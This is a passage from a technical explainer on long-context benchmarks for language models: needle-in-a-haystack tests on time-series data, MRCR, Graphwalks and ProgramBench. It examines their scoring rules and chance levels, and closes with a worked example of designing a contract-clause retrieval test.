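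Power is simpler because a house's total is the sum of what its appliances draw. The script picks a period when the kettle was off and adds a real recording of that kettle to the total. If the house was drawing 300 watts and the kettle drew 3,000, the new total is 3,300, which is what the meter would have shown. The event keeps its full duration because duration helps identify an appliance. In these houses, the median microwave use lasted 52 seconds and the median dishwasher cycle lasted 85 minutes.

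#### Using natural stretches

For sleep and ECG data, the script cuts a window from a recording and generates questions from the recording's existing labels. Nothing is inserted, so the window has no seams, but the tester has less control over what it contains. Long windows contain nearly every kind of event, so the answer to "Is there any atrial fibrillation?" is almost always yes. Zumarraga and colleagues dropped such questions at the longest lengths.

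### Checking for a visible seam

Zumarraga and colleagues checked the wrist insertions by training XGBoost, a standard decision-tree classifier, to separate edited windows from untouched ones. The planted piece showed the same activity as its background but came from a different person, so the classifier could succeed only by detecting traces of the editing.

They measured the classifier's success by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen edited window higher than a randomly chosen untouched one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. This classifier's AUC was 0.499 for two-second windows and 0.490 for three-second windows, so it detected no seam.

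Zumarraga and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable classifier might find a seam. With 500 test windows, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.026, so a true AUC of 0.54 would still fit the result. A more serious weakness is that the planted pieces were much shorter than the benchmark's planted movements, which last several seconds. The pieces filled 2% to 8% of each window, which is 4 to 24 readings, or less than a quarter of a second. The check would be much more convincing with full-length events and a classifier that can recognise a seam wherever it falls.

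There was no such check for household power. Zumarraga and colleagues argue that it would be the wrong test, because a kettle usually runs when people are home and using other appliances, and a classifier could detect that other activity. This is a fair objection to that comparison, but it leaves the power insertions untested. A tester could instead replace one real use of the kettle with another from the same house, leaving everything else unchanged.

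The paper's limitations section discusses inserting events only for the accelerometer data, but its table of datasets lists the household power events as planted too. Someone who read only the limitations section could wrongly conclude that the power events were natural.

### Ten tasks

Each combination of task and length has about 150 test questions, for a total of about 24,500. The examples in the table come from the wrist data.

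| Task | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there manual work in this recording? | Yes or no |
| Localisation | When did the sports bout occur? | Time interval |
| Counting | How many standing bouts occurred? | Number |
| Ordering | Did sports occur before sleep? | Yes or no |
| State query | What was the overall activity when the vehicle activity occurred? | Activity |
| Antecedent | What came just before bicycling? | Activity |
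| Comparison | What was the longest period without household chores? | Time interval |
| Multi-hop | When did the third sports bout after the mixed activity occur? | Time interval |
| Anomaly detection | Is there an anomaly? | Yes or no, with its type |
| Anomaly localisation | Is there an anomaly, and if so, when? | No, or type and time interval |

The definition of an anomaly differs by dataset. In the wrist data it is vigorous movement in a restful recording or the reverse, and in the sleep data it is a disturbance such as a pause in breathing. In the power data, the script either cuts an appliance's cycle short or multiplies its power by 1.5 to 2.5, up to a limit of 3,500 watts. The average kettle peaks at 3,128 watts, so this limit can leave an "abnormal" kettle only 12% above normal. Even with the correct list of events, accuracy on detecting power anomalies was only 69% to 83%.

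#### Scoring a time interval

Zumarraga and colleagues scored predicted time intervals by intersection over union (IoU), since exact match would be too strict. IoU is the time the predicted and true intervals share, divided by the total time they cover together. An answer passes if its IoU is at least 0.25.

Suppose an event ran from 10:00 to 10:10 and the model answers 10:05 to 10:20. The two intervals share 5 minutes and together cover 20, so the IoU is 5/20 = 0.25, which just passes. This is lenient, since the predicted interval starts halfway through the event and ends ten minutes late.

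The rule also makes it possible to calculate how often a guess would pass. If a guess has the right length w and its centre is off by d, with d no larger than w, then

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

If a guessed window has the same width w as the event and is offset from it by d, their intersection over union is (w − d)/(w + d), which is at least 0.25 when d is at most 0.6w. In a recording of length W, a random guess therefore passes with a probability of about 1.2w/W. For a six-second event, that is 7.2% in 100 seconds, 0.8% in 15 minutes and 0.1% in two hours. Some of the drop in scores on longer recordings comes from fewer lucky guesses, so testers should report the chance level at every length.

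### What the models could find

Zumarraga and colleagues tested four time-series language models, which feed a signal into a language model along with the question. All four used Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. OpenTSLM-Flamingo compresses any recording into 64 vectors, and ITFormer uses a short summary. ChatTS passes the signal to the language model in small patches, and ChatTime turns every reading into a token.

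#### How much Flamingo compresses

Flamingo's original design cuts the signal into patches of four readings. Two hours at 100 readings a second is 720,000 readings per channel, or 180,000 patches. Compressing these into 64 vectors means each one has to represent about 2,800 patches on average, or nearly two minutes of movement. A six-second event is therefore easily lost, much as a needle is in a text model with a fixed-size memory.

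Compression does less harm when the question is about the recording as a whole. In an earlier version of the study, Flamingo's score for naming the main activity, averaged equally over the activities, rose from 32.9% to 41.4% as recordings grew from 2.56 seconds to 15 minutes. Over the same range, its accuracy on the needle tasks fell from 29.6% to 23.2%.

But this drop was weak evidence that events were harder to find in longer recordings. About two-thirds of it came from the state query, which a model can often answer in a very short recording by naming the activity that fills it. In most tasks, the planted events in the 2.56-second recordings also lasted no more than about a quarter of a second, which is hardly long enough to recognise an activity.

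#### ARTS

Zumarraga and colleagues also built ARTS, a system that gives a frontier language model a list of events instead of the signal. A specialised classifier first labels the recording in short windows, for example every 10 seconds for movement and every 30 seconds for sleep stages. The software then merges neighbouring windows with the same label into events and lists each event with its start and end time. The language model reads this list with the question and can call tools to look up part of the recording.

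The table shows accuracy on localisation in percent. The oracle baseline is the score with the correct list of events supplied as text.

| Signal and length | Chance | Flamingo | ARTS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist, 100 seconds | 8 | 12 | 41 | 100 |
| Wrist, 2 hours | 0 | 0 | 55 | 100 |
| ECG, 100 seconds | 6 | 9 | 32 | 99 |
| ECG, 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 26 | 99 |
| Sleep, 15 minutes | 17 | 5 | 34 | 100 |
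| Sleep, 9 hours | 1 | 1 | 6 | 100 |
| Power, 15 minutes | 18 | 33 | 73 | 91 |
| Power, 24 hours | 3 | 7 | 44 | 92 |

The oracle baseline averaged 93% to 97% across all tasks in each dataset. Flamingo and ITFormer located almost no events in one- to two-hour wrist and ECG recordings. Even in 100-second recordings, they showed hardly any ability to locate events: both scored within four points of chance, and the standard error of each score can reach four points.

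The clearest exception was household power, where ChatTime located 51% of the events in 15-minute recordings and 40% in two-hour ones, far above chance. But it ran out of memory on the 9- and 24-hour power recordings and on every wrist, sleep and ECG recording. ChatTS could process wrist and ECG recordings only when they were 100 seconds long, and it couldn't process sleep recordings at all. Averaging over the lengths a model can handle would leave out its hardest cases, so Zumarraga and colleagues compared pairs of models only where both had produced results.

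#### High scores without finding the event

On the antecedent task, Flamingo and ITFormer both scored 75% with 15 minutes of sleep data, against a chance level of 20%. Sleep stages tend to follow a familiar order, so a model can often name the previous stage from the question alone. The wrist events were planted at random, so a model can't rely on a familiar order, and the same two models scored between 7% and 17%, around the chance level of 10%. Testing the models on the sleep questions without the signal would show how much of the 75% depended on it.

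The scores for anomaly localisation in the wrist data are even easier to misread. With two-hour recordings, Flamingo scored 48% and ARTS 21%, against a reported chance level of 0%. But that chance level leaves out answers of "no", which count as correct when there is no anomaly. About half of the recordings seem to have no anomaly, judging by the chance figures. A model that always answered "no" would therefore score about 50%, so Flamingo may not have located any anomalies.

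#### Where ARTS fails

ARTS had the best average on all four datasets. On the same tasks and lengths, it beat Flamingo 43.6% to 29.0% on wrist data, 40.7% to 33.8% on sleep, 51.3% to 41.6% on ECG and 51.9% to 34.6% on power. Its small lead over ChatTime on power, 57.3% to 52.3%, could be due to chance.

On the sleep data, ARTS's average accuracy fell from 55% at 100 seconds to 24% at nine hours. This comparison exaggerates the effect of length, because the 100-second average covers only the two anomaly tasks, while the nine-hour average covers eight. On the eight tasks used at both 15 minutes and nine hours, accuracy fell from 44% to 24%, while chance accuracy fell from 20% to 12%. Flamingo averaged 27% on these tasks at nine hours, so ARTS no longer led.

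ARTS counted correctly in only 3% of the nine-hour recordings, and classifier errors are a likely cause. The sleep-stage classifier labels about 75% of its 30-second windows correctly. Nine hours contain 1,080 windows, so roughly 270 labels would be wrong, and a single wrong label can split one period of sleep in two.

### Is perception the bottleneck?

Zumarraga and colleagues infer from the oracle scores that the models reason well enough and fail mainly at perceiving the signal. The scores are good evidence that reasoning over a clean list is easy. But besides removing the need for perception, the list replaces up to millions of readings with a short text, where the event's name appears exactly as it does in the question.

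The language models may also be too small. Flamingo, ITFormer and ChatTS use a billion-parameter model whose main weights stayed fixed during training, while ARTS uses a frontier model. ARTS also has a specialised classifier, a text list and tools, so its lead can't be attributed to any one of these. It had a further advantage on ECG data because one of its classifiers examines windows centred on heartbeats already marked in the dataset.

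The earlier version of the study partly addresses the objection about size. Zumarraga and colleagues trained Flamingo, with the same small language model, on wrist recordings accompanied by the correct list of events. It answered 86.8% of the questions correctly, with accuracy between 82% and 91% at every length. A small model can therefore do most of this reasoning, at least after training. The figure may be somewhat high because the example prompt marks the planted events with the word "inserted", which identifies the relevant lines.

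ChatTime keeps every reading, so its good results on household power fit the perception explanation. But it was also the only one of the four whose language model received extra training beyond its input layer, so either difference could explain its advantage.

When a model has to locate an event, the main problem is probably perception, which can fail at several steps. The encoder may miss the event, the compression may discard it, or the language model may be unable to interpret the vectors it receives. Giving the small model ARTS's imperfect list would show how much the frontier model contributes, and giving the frontier model the signal itself would show the classifier's contribution.

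### Later tests

*Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (2026) describes TS-Haystack as the closest existing test of whether time-series models can keep and recover a specific event, but not yet a mature standard. Newer tests fill some of its gaps.

#### The same model with and without code

*TimeRLM* (Zumarraga, Steno and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of giving a signal to the same language models. Its test, AnomalyXL, generates artificial signals of 16,384 to 131,072 readings and disturbs 8 to 256 of those readings, for example with a spike or a change of level. A seam between the disturbance and the rest of the signal is not a problem here, because the disturbance is the needle the model has to find.

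The score is the IoU, so a model gets partial credit for a rough answer. When the model also has to name the type of event, a wrong type scores zero.

| How the model receives the signal | GPT-5.5, locate | GPT-5.5, name and locate | Qwen3.5-4B, locate | Qwen3.5-4B, name and locate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the prompt | 0.096 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| A plot | 0.329 | 0.043 | 0.105 | 0.012 |
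| Through code it writes | 0.677 | 0.717 | 0.205 | 0.119 |

GPT-5.5 improved greatly when it could inspect the signal with code. This is better evidence for the perception explanation than ARTS's lead, because the language model is the same with and without code. GPT-5.5 also did far better with code than the small Qwen model, so model size mattered too.

The "locate" scores need a correction because 39 of the 200 recordings contain no event. Reporting no event earns full marks on those recordings, so a model that always did so would score 0.195. Qwen's 0.205 with code is hardly better. The "name and locate" task has no empty recordings, so Qwen's 0.119 there is clearer evidence that code helped it find some events.

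GPT-5.5 may have scored low with numbers partly because data was lost. When a signal was too long for the prompt, the software kept only readings at regular intervals, so a short event could disappear, just as a brief needle can fall between two sampled video frames. GPT-5.5's score for locating events fell from 0.48 at the shortest length to 0.16 at the longest with a plot, but stayed between 0.61 and 0.79 with code.

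AnomalyXL also shows how much the answer format matters. A conventional anomaly detector with no language model scored 0.981 when it chose the approximate start time from a few options, but only 0.160 when it had to give the interval, a weakness that a multiple-choice test alone would have hidden almost entirely.

Results on artificial signals poorly predicted results on real ones. Training on AnomalyXL raised Qwen's score for locating events from 0.205 to 0.538, but the trained model scored only 0.016 on real ECGs and 0.002 on sleep recordings. The best system, GPT-5.5 with code and the ability to call copies of itself, scored about 0.27 on both.

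Code also had no clear benefit on *ARFBench* (2026), a set of questions about measurements from 63 real software incidents. When Zumarraga, Steno and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 306 of the multiple-choice questions, it answered 61.4% correctly with code and plots and 59.5% with a plot alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

#### Natural seizures in brain recordings

*EEG-Video-R1* (2026) applies the needle design to electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. Each input is a 10-, 20-, 40- or 60-minute excerpt with exactly one labelled seizure. The excerpt is unedited, so the seizure keeps its natural surroundings, but the tester can partly control its position by choosing where the excerpt starts. The model, which had trained on recordings of at most 30 minutes, did better than its base model at every length and position. Its results depended more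 on the recording's length than on the seizure's position.

Tools don't remove the limits on input length. In one case from *EEGAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol used tools to search a one-hour EEG for seizures. Scanning the hour in 10-second steps produced more output than the tool could return, so the model switched to 15-second steps. Its answer was a partial miss, although the coarser scan may not have been the reason. A tester can check this by repeating the search with a higher output limit.

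## What a score predicts and which test to choose

By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had dropped the plain needle test from the long-context results of several major releases. The only long-context test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, is Graphwalks, in which a model follows links in a long list. By September, the only entry under the long-context heading in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was ProgramBench, a programming test. The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* has no long-context test.

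OpenAI and Google use MRCR, in which a model must return one of several near-identical passages from a long conversation. It is the only long-context test in the results table of OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* and in Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

By mid-2024, the best models scored almost perfectly on the plain test, so it was no longer useful for comparing them. Some smaller developers still run it, including the makers of SAGE Celer 2.6.

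### MRCR

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can work out what a phrase refers to in a conversation with many turns. Suppose a user has asked for and received hundreds of short pieces of writing, including eight different poems about tapirs. At the end, the user asks for the sixth poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce it word for word.

In an "8-needle" test, eight passages fit the description, but one is the right answer and the other seven are distractors. Searching for "poem about tapirs" finds all eight, and picking one of them at random would be right one time in eight. The model also has to keep track of their order.

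In OpenAI's public version, the reply must begin with a random code from the question, and a reply without the code scores zero. A program compares the rest with the correct passage:

score = 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters, and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. If both texts are 1,000 characters long and 900 characters match, the score is 1,800 / 2,000 = 0.9.

A wrong poem usually gets some credit on MRCR, because any two English texts share some strings of letters. If wrong poems scored 10% on average, a model that returned the right poem half the time would score 55%, so an MRCR score is not a pass rate. A low score can come from miscounting the requests or from copying the right poem badly, and a tester has to read the replies to find out which.

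| Model | Version of the test | Input length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 256,000 to 512,000 | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | Average up to 128,000 | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Google | Average up to 128,000 | 93.5% |
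| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | Average up to 128,000 | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 1 million | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Google | Average up to 128,000 | 81.5% |

The scores in the two companies' tables for GPT-5.6 Terra (93.5%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (91.5%) are not evidence of which model reads long inputs better, because Terra's score is for much shorter inputs and a different version of the test.

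Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gives a cumulative score at 128,000 tokens, which averages results over lengths up to that point, while its million-token score covers only that length. A cumulative score can hide a steep drop at the longest length. If a model scored 100% at 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, 95% at 64,000 and 60% at 128,000, with equally many prompts at each length, its average would be 91%.

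Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the model scored 54.0% at a million tokens, about twice the score of earlier Gemini models but far below its own 91.8% on shorter inputs. The model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, published a month later, gives only the 128,000-token average, although the model accepts a million tokens. Buyers who plan to use the full window need the million-token score.

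Companies often run these comparisons themselves. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash states that Google computed every model's MRCR score, and that the million-token version of the test does not fit into the context windows of other companies' models. Google has published the full dataset, so outsiders can check its scores.

### Graphwalks

OpenAI introduced Graphwalks in 2025. The input is a long list of links between nodes, each of which has a random string of digits and letters as its name. Here is a small version with single letters:

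A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D, D → E

One task asks for a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. The parents of D are B and C. The other task, breadth-first search (BFS), asks for all the nodes a given number of steps from a starting node. The only node two steps from A is D.

To find a node's parents, a model has to pick out every link that ends at that node, much like RULER's task with many values for one key. BFS repeats this kind of search at each step, so a model that misses a node early can also miss every node beyond it.

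The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, as in *AbsenceBench*. If a model answers B, C and E when asked for the parents of D, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.8.

Anthropic made two corrections to the published test. The original scoring gave zero for correctly answering that A has no parents, because the set of right answers was empty. Anthropic gives this answer full marks. It also reworded the BFS question, which could be taken to mean every node up to the given depth. Under that interpretation, the answer to the example above would be B, C and D, which would score only 0.5.

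The table shows F1 as a percentage. Anthropic averaged its own models' results over five trials.

| Task and input length | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.3 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million | 83.3 | 56.6 | 48.6 | 58.5 |
| BFS, 256,000 tokens | 85.9 | 76.9 | 61.1 | 73.7 |
| BFS, 1 million | 68.1 | 40.3 | 16.3 | 45.4 |

Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI used the original rules, part of GPT-5.5's deficit comes from the scoring.

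The million-token Graphwalks prompts are slightly too long for Anthropic's public service, so customers cannot reproduce those results or send inputs of that size. The 256,000-token scores better predict the performance they will get. Even these scores predict little about how an agent that can run code will perform, because a short program can solve Graphwalks exactly.

### ProgramBench

ProgramBench is much closer to real work. An agent without internet access receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests check the result. Opus 4.8 passed 79% of them with one session of up to a million tokens, and 88% with up to five such sessions.

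An agent that forgets what it learned about the program 500,000 tokens ago will probably score lower. But it can also fail because it programs badly, and the score doesn't separate these two causes. It is therefore almost no help in judging whether a model can find a clause on page 300.

Agents also don't always keep the whole history in the context window. In one of its web-search tests, Anthropic had software summarise the context once it reached 200,000 tokens, although the model could take in a million. OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows in the coding tool Codex, because repeated summaries can lose details. A needle test of the model alone wouldn't detect such losses. To detect them, a tester has to use the finished product, plant the needle early in a session and ask about it after the software has summarised the text around it.

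### Do synthetic scores predict real work?

*HELMET* compared 59 models on synthetic tasks and on realistic ones, such as summarising documents and answering questions from retrieved passages. Scores on simple needle tests did not reliably predict scores on the realistic tasks. One reason is saturation, where most models score close to 100% and their scores are too similar to predict which will write better summaries.

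The realistic tasks also correlated only weakly with each other, so a model that summarises well may be poor at citing its sources. *HELMET* recommends question answering over retrieved passages as a quick check during development, because it predicted performance on the other realistic tasks better than the synthetic tests did.

MRCR is harder to saturate, but it may not predict performance on real work much better. The table compares MRCR scores with two other results from Google DeepMind's August card, with each model's rank in brackets.

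| Model | MRCR | Complex legal work | Expert questions on PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.0 (1) | 90.7 (1) | 34.0 (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5 (2) | 85.2 (3) | 24.7 (3) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8 (3) | 85.1 (4) | 22.0 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.5 (4) | 90.1 (2) | 28.0 (2) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

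ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For MRCR and legal work, the rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The sum of their squares is 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The PDF questions also give 0.4. A law firm choosing by MRCR score would have ranked Sonnet 5 last, although it nearly tied for first on the legal tasks.

Four models are far too few to show whether MRCR scores predict performance on legal work. Two random rankings of four models would agree at least this well 38% of the time, and the rankings are identical if Sonnet 5 is left out. Legal work also takes skills that MRCR doesn't test. Still, the example shows that a buyer who relies on a single long-context score can badly misjudge a particular model.

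#### Questions about whole novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, which tests models' comprehension of entire books. Readers of 67 recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. A model receives the book with one claim at a time and gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing scores 25%.

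GPT-4o did best, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. If its errors on the two claims were independent, it would have judged about 75% of single claims correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the open models beat guessing, even though they had scored well on synthetic tests. Models did better on pairs that could be checked against a single sentence in the book than on pairs that required understanding the whole story.

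These are 2024 models, and current ones would very likely score higher. But a needle test still measures only whether a model can find a sentence, so a model can do well on it and understand a long story poorly.

#### Better synthetic tests

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) presents a synthetic test meant to be more realistic but still controllable. The haystack consists of invented biographies and the needle is one of them, so it fits its surroundings and every other biography is a natural distractor. A simple question might ask where one person was born, and a harder one might ask which of two people is older.

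Most of the 18 models tested had trouble with meaning and with simple reasoning about facts they had retrieved, and they became less trustworthy as the input grew. The paper attributes the weaknesses of earlier synthetic tests to needles that don't fit the text, needles that are numbers, and a lack of distractors. A tester can change all three design choices and still generate the questions with a script.

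### Why run synthetic tests at all?

Chroma argues that strong needle scores have created the impression that long context is "largely solved". That is a good reason to run other tests alongside a needle test.

If a model mislabels a claim about a novel, the cause could be the book's length, the position of the evidence, the wording of the claim or the difficulty of the inference. The tester can't vary these one at a time, as they can with a planted fact. A novel also stops being unseen text once a developer trains a model on it or on its reviews.

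Synthetic tests are most useful as a minimum check. A model that can't find a plainly worded clause in 100,000 tokens is unlikely to find a vaguely worded one, so a failure can rule a model out for a few dollars. A model that passes still needs harder tests. Testers should read the replies before accepting a failure, because the model may have refused to answer, as Claude 2.1 did.

### Matching the test to the job

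The choice of test depends on the questions users will ask and the documents they will use. These determine what to plant, how many needles to use, which distractors to include and how long the inputs should be. The tester sets a pass mark before running anything, and adds a small set of real questions with known answers.

| Intended use | What to plant | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a record by its exact number | One record among many with similar numbers | RULER's many-keys tasks, key-value retrieval |
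| Find a passage from a question in the user's own words | A passage that shares no key words with the question | NoLiMa |
| Return one particular draft from a long conversation | Several near-identical drafts | MRCR |
| Follow references from one record to another | A chain of linked records | Graphwalks, *Needle Threading* |
| List every warning in a manual | Several warnings, without telling the model how many | The marked-keys task in *Needle Threading* |
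| Judge a claim about a whole book | Nothing, because the evidence is spread through the text | NoCha |

#### An example with contracts

A company has 400 supplier contracts of about 12,000 tokens each and wants to know which ones let the supplier end the agreement without giving a reason. Missing such a clause could be expensive, while a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute.

The company must first decide how many contracts to put in one prompt. Reading all of them takes about 400 × 12,000 = 4.8 million input tokens, whether one at a time or in batches of ten, so batching saves almost nothing on input. It makes sense mainly when an answer depends on several documents, as when an amendment in one file cancels a clause in another. The test should therefore compare prompts of one, five and ten contracts, or 12,000, 60,000 and 120,000 tokens.

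For the needles, a lawyer writes 20 versions of the clause. One might read "The Vendor may bring this Agreement to an end at any time on ninety days' notice." The question is "Which suppliers can walk away without a reason?", which shares no useful words with the clause. The script replaces the contract's existing termination clause with the new one, because a contract with both might contradict itself. The script also has to use the contract's terms in the new clause, because "Vendor" would stand out in a document that uses "Supplier" everywhere else.

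Good distractors are clauses that let only the customer end the contract, or that let the supplier end it only if the customer doesn't pay. Real contracts contain many of them, so the company can keep them in the filler. But someone has to check the filler for clauses that do answer the question.

At each length, the company runs 200 prompts with one planted clause and 50 with none. It wants a model that finds more than 95% of the clauses, so it allows at most four misses in 200. A model that really found only 95% would pass less than 3% of the time. The company also limits false alarms, for example to 5% of the contracts without the clause. It sets both limits before seeing the results, because afterwards it would be tempted to pick limits that its favourite model meets.

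The whole test uses 250 × (12,000 + 60,000 + 120,000) = 48 million input tokens. The input costs $384 with Claude Fable 5.2, at Anthropic's price of $8 per million tokens, and $36 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, at Google's introductory price of $0.75 per million. Replies and reasoning cost extra, and the two models won't split the contracts into the same number of tokens.

If a model passes with one contract in the prompt and fails with ten, the company should send contracts one at a time. If it fails even with one, a shorter prompt is unlikely to be enough, and the next step is to run the control with the needle alone. A few prompts with three planted clauses would show whether the model retrieves all of them or only one.

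Finally, the company asks the same question about 60 contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed. Real contracts can be harder than those with planted clauses, because the right to leave may depend on a definition 40 pages earlier or appear in a badly scanned appendix. If only 20 of the 60 contain the clause, this test can detect only large problems. But each miss shows a difficulty that the planted clauses left out, and a lawyer can write new needles that include it.

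### What a published score has to state

A reader can interpret someone else's score only with the following information:

- the exact model version, the date, and the reasoning setting with its token limit;
- the name and version of the test, how many needles it plants and how many the model must return;
- the input length in the model's own tokens, and whether the score is for that length or an average up to it;
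- the needle depths, the filler and the distractors;
- the full prompt, including any words that start the model's answer;
- the scoring rule and the score that guessing would get;
- the number of different prompts behind each figure;
- how many replies were refusals or ran out of tokens;
- the same model's score on short inputs or on the evidence alone;
- whether the model could run code or search, and whether software shortened the input;
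- who ran the rival models, and with what settings.

OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra are the highest the model reached at any reasoning effort setting, so a customer who picks a cheaper setting may get worse results. Reporting the highest score also favours lucky runs. If five settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best of the five would be about 2.3 points too high on average.
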